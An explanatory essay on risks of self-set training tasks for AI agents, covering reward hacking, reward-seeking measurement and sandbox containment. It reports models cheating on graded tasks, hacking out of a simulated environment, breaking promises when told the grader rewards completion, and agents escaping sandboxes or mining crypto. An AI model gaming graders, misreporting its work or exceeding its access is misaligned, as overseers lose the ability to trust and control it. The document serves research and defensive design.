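OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Self-set tasks could easily have this fault, since proposers write many impossible ones. An impossible task normally just wastes compute. But if the agent can find an illegitimate way to pass, every successful rollout of that task is a cheat, so a method that trains only on successes will train only on cheating for that task. A proposer that is itself being trained could also be rewarded for the task, since the solver now passes some of the time.

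The Code-as-Task filter gives some protection here, but it keeps tasks whose instructions leave out necessary information, and these may be just as impossible for a solver. A developer could also let the solver report that a task can't be done, and reward it when the report is correct.

The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment on the effects of training on such faulty tasks. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training environments they could find. The model then cheated on many graded tasks and hacked its way out of a simulation of the conditions at OpenAI. But when there was no sign of grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded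 and making a grader clearly visible.

Capable models can have low cheating rates. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated 10% of the time or more.

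### Does variety teach agents to seek reward?

The model in Qi and colleagues' experiment behaved differently when it could see a grader, the process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency directly. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking. For example, a model working as a shop assistant may earn more reward because it has learned to ask for the customer's postcode, even if it has no notion of reward.

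Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore used invented documents, such as articles and memos, to train two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developers prefer. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy coding tasks in which it could break an explicit promise in order to finish.

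They applied this test to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one saved early and one saved late in a long period of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

To compare changes at different starting rates, the researchers measure their coding-style results on a log-odds scale. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates under the two beliefs, the gap is

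$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

On this scale, the gap in promise-breaking grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

The promise test's results might be specific to honesty, so the researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader rose during training. Choices between the preferences of two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. The researchers had first checked the method on short Python tasks, where it correctly identified whether they had trained a model to please the grader, users or leaders. All these measurements concern coding, so they may not describe how the same models behave in ordinary conversation.

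Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may not always produce reward-seekers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and didn't find it. The study was a course project and covered only one family of models.

In the o3 results, reward-seeking increased with the amount of training. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

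The post uses a simple mathematical model to explain why this might happen. An agent can succeed in an environment by using a skill specific to that environment or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. Training strengthens whichever approach the agent used, but reasoning about graders may carry over to other environments better than the specific skill does.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 units of practice to split evenly among environments. Local skills don't carry over between environments, but practice in one environment strengthens the reward-seeking habit in every other environment by a tenth as much. With one environment, the local skill and the habit can each receive up to 100 units. With 50 environments, each local skill can receive up to 2 units. The habit can receive up to 11.8 units in each environment, almost six times as much, because it gets 2 units directly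 and 9.8 from the 98 units of practice elsewhere.

If the prediction is right, the variety that stops an agent from overfitting could also make it more likely to seek reward. That would be a problem for self-set tasks, because variety is their main appeal. Barber and Denain warn that without diverse, high-quality environments, labs that spend more compute on reinforcement learning risk wasting much of it, and a model that writes its own tasks can supply variety cheaply.

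But the same argument applies to any habit that is useful in many settings. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which carries over well without involving reward-seeking. Reading the instruction carefully and checking the result before stopping are also general habits. If every check matched its instruction, an agent with those habits could earn as much reward as one that reasoned about the grader. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage when a check rewards something other than the instructed task. The importance of variety may therefore depend on how often self-written checks are wrong.

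The systems also differ in how varied their training environments are. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiments, each model trained in one environment and mostly learned that environment's quirks. SPADE writes new environments throughout training, so the prediction applies to it much more directly. But even trained proposers tend to repeat a few templates, and training on many near-copies of one task would give a general habit little advantage.

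Højmark and colleagues followed a single training run at OpenAI and didn't vary who wrote the tasks. No one seems to have tested the prediction about variety on self-set tasks either. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model on 1, 10 and 100 self-written environments, with the same total number of rollouts, and then giving each copy the two sets of invented documents. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar series of experiments on small models, and describes its own assumptions as "possibly unrealistic". *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers analyse the results.

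### Does a learnability reward create a drive to improve?

Some of the later systems use learnability rewards, which might seem to give the model a drive to improve itself. That drive would be worrying in an agent with real tools, because the agent might try to get more computing power or resist having its training stopped.

A model doesn't necessarily learn to pursue what its training rewards. The learnability reward makes the proposer more likely to write tasks of a certain difficulty. The proposer might do this by learning that tasks with three linked lookups tend to earn more reward than tasks with one, without representing the solver's progress at all. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish earning a reward from pursuing it.

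Explorer-Zero's reward measures how difficult a task is for the solver now. It is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and zero once the solver has mastered everything. A proposer that pursued this reward would therefore have a reason to keep the solver mediocre, for instance by setting tasks whose answers the solver can only guess. This would be a problem, but it is close to the opposite of a drive to improve. CompassPlay's reward comes closer to rewarding improvement, because it estimates whether a task would help the solver with other problems.

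A drive to improve could still spread if it happened to help the proposer write better-paid tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for how quickly a behaviour spreads under GRPO. If the behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts, and those rollouts have an average advantage of $\bar A$ over the rest of their group, then each batch of training changes its log-weight by

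$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. A behaviour in 1% of rollouts with an advantage of 0.2 gains $0.002\,\kappa\eta$ per batch. With no advantage it gains nothing, however common it is. The Beam team compared predictions from an equation of this kind with the results of 318 training runs. Those predictions concerned gains in reward for qualities that the developers were trying to teach, so they don't establish that the rule works for hidden motives.

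The rule does show that researchers would have to measure how often, before training, a proposer reasons about becoming more capable, and whether it earns more reward when it does. Nobody seems to have published either measurement.

This concern doesn't apply to the original Self-Challenging Agent, because its proposer is frozen. Developers can also steer training towards useful tasks without rewarding any model for it. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a separate sampling program chooses among environments according to how much progress the model is making in each, but the model isn't rewarded for that progress. The full mix has 147 environments and about 2.2 million tasks.

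The contrastive test could help to show whether a trained proposer has a drive to improve. Researchers could teach one copy that the grader rewards long tasks but that short tasks improve the solver most, and teach another copy the reverse. Three results are possible:

- Each copy writes the tasks that it believes will improve the solver, even though it expects a lower reward. This would support the idea of a drive to improve.
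- Each copy writes the tasks that it believes the grader rewards, which would point to reward-seeking.
- Both copies write the same kinds of task as before. This would suggest that the proposer is following a habit.

Stronger evidence would come from how an agent behaves when it isn't writing tasks. If an agent gave up success on an ordinary job to get more practice for itself, and an otherwise identical agent with a frozen proposer didn't, the learnability reward would be a likely cause.

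### Keeping training contained

Developers can reduce all these risks by controlling what an agent can reach during training, whatever its motives. Resetting ROME's environment wouldn't have undone a connection that ROME had already made or recovered the computing time it had spent on mining. *Let It Flow* also describes a system that runs each task in its own sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, and limits each sandbox's network access. It's unclear from the account of the incident whether those limits were already in place. Either way, developers have to test whether the isolation works rather than assume it does because the tasks are simulated.

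The scale of current training makes unrequested actions harder to catch. In DSec, DeepSeek's system, one unit of about 160 machines handles around 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at once, too many for people to watch individually. If one sandbox in a million let an agent reach something it shouldn't, this would happen about three times a day.

Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek designed the system assuming that an agent's actions are "untrustworthy". The servers that train the model and the sandboxes that run its code are on separate networks, with one permitted path between them. Each sandbox also has its own network rules, which might allow downloads from a particular library of Python packages but block a library for another programming language.

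The system also supports building training environments, and authorised agents can manage its resources through the same interface as people. An agent can create a project within an existing one and pass on part of its allowance of computing power, but it can't grant permissions it doesn't hold, and the new project can't exceed the original's limits.

The same rule would suit a proposer that builds environments, because none of its environments could have more access than the proposer has. It wouldn't help if the proposer already had too much access. A request for a DSec sandbox normally includes the sandbox's network rules, so a proposer that wrote the whole request would be choosing its own restrictions. It would be safer for people to set the network rules in advance.

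Developers can also restrict the proposer's tools. In the shop, a proposer could explore with only the eight tools that can't change the database, and a program could then run its example solution on a fresh copy. Explorer-Zero's proposer also needs the other tools because it creates a task by carrying it out, so it should work only in a copy that a program can reset. On live websites, which can't be reset, limiting the proposer to reading would prevent most accidental changes, but it would also rule out most of the tasks that make self-set tool use different from answering questions.

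No single barrier is enough to contain agents. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service in the company's own infrastructure, and the company concludes that its security controls need to be independent of one another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes monitoring agents for signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and using those signs to decide whether to continue or modify a run. Similar monitoring might have caught ROME's actions in its logs, which the team examined only after the firewall alerts.

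The ROME team also tried to change the agent's behaviour. It built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding job in which altering protected system files looks like a shortcut, and prepared example rollouts that avoid these hazards, to be used in later training. A proposer could also write such tasks, but people would still have to decide which actions count as unauthorised.
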